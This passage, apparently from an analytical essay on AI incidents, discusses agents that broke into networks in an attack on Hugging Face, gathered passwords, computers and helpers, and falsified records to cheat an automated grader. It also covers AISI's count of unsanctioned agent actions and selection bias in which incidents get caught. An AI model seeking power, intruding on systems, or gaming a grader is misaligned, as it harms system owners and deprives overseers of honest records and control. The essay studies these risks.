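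None of the agents was pursuing power over a long period. Claudius was trying to run a shop, and people chose the spies' targets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents' whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test. These agents did seek power on a small scale, gathering passwords, computers and helpers because they were useful. But this lasted days, and in the cases investigators saw where the agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they were trying to fool an automated grader, not people. An AI trying to deceive people would probably be more careful about what it wrote in its reasoning.

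One of the investigators was still alarmed. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it may be the last. That fits the worry that more capable AIs will stop making clumsy attempts. But over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, so the next model would have to behave very differently, or judge much better what people can detect, to give no warning.

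It is also hard to know how typical these agents were, because careless agents are easier to catch. Suppose that 100 agents break into company networks, and half of them are careless. If defenders catch 80% of the careless agents and 10% of the careful ones, the public hears about 45 cases, 40 of which involve careless agents. That is nearly nine in ten, though only half of all the agents were careless. The known cases also leave out agents that failed before anyone noticed them, which biases the sample in the other direction. Companies also choose much of what they disclose about their own models.

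AISI's figures avoid part of this problem because they come from a known number of runs. AISI reported no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. All 19 of the actions it did find failed, but even 19 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. One model was responsible for 17 of the 19, so they were probably not independent, and the true rate could be higher still.
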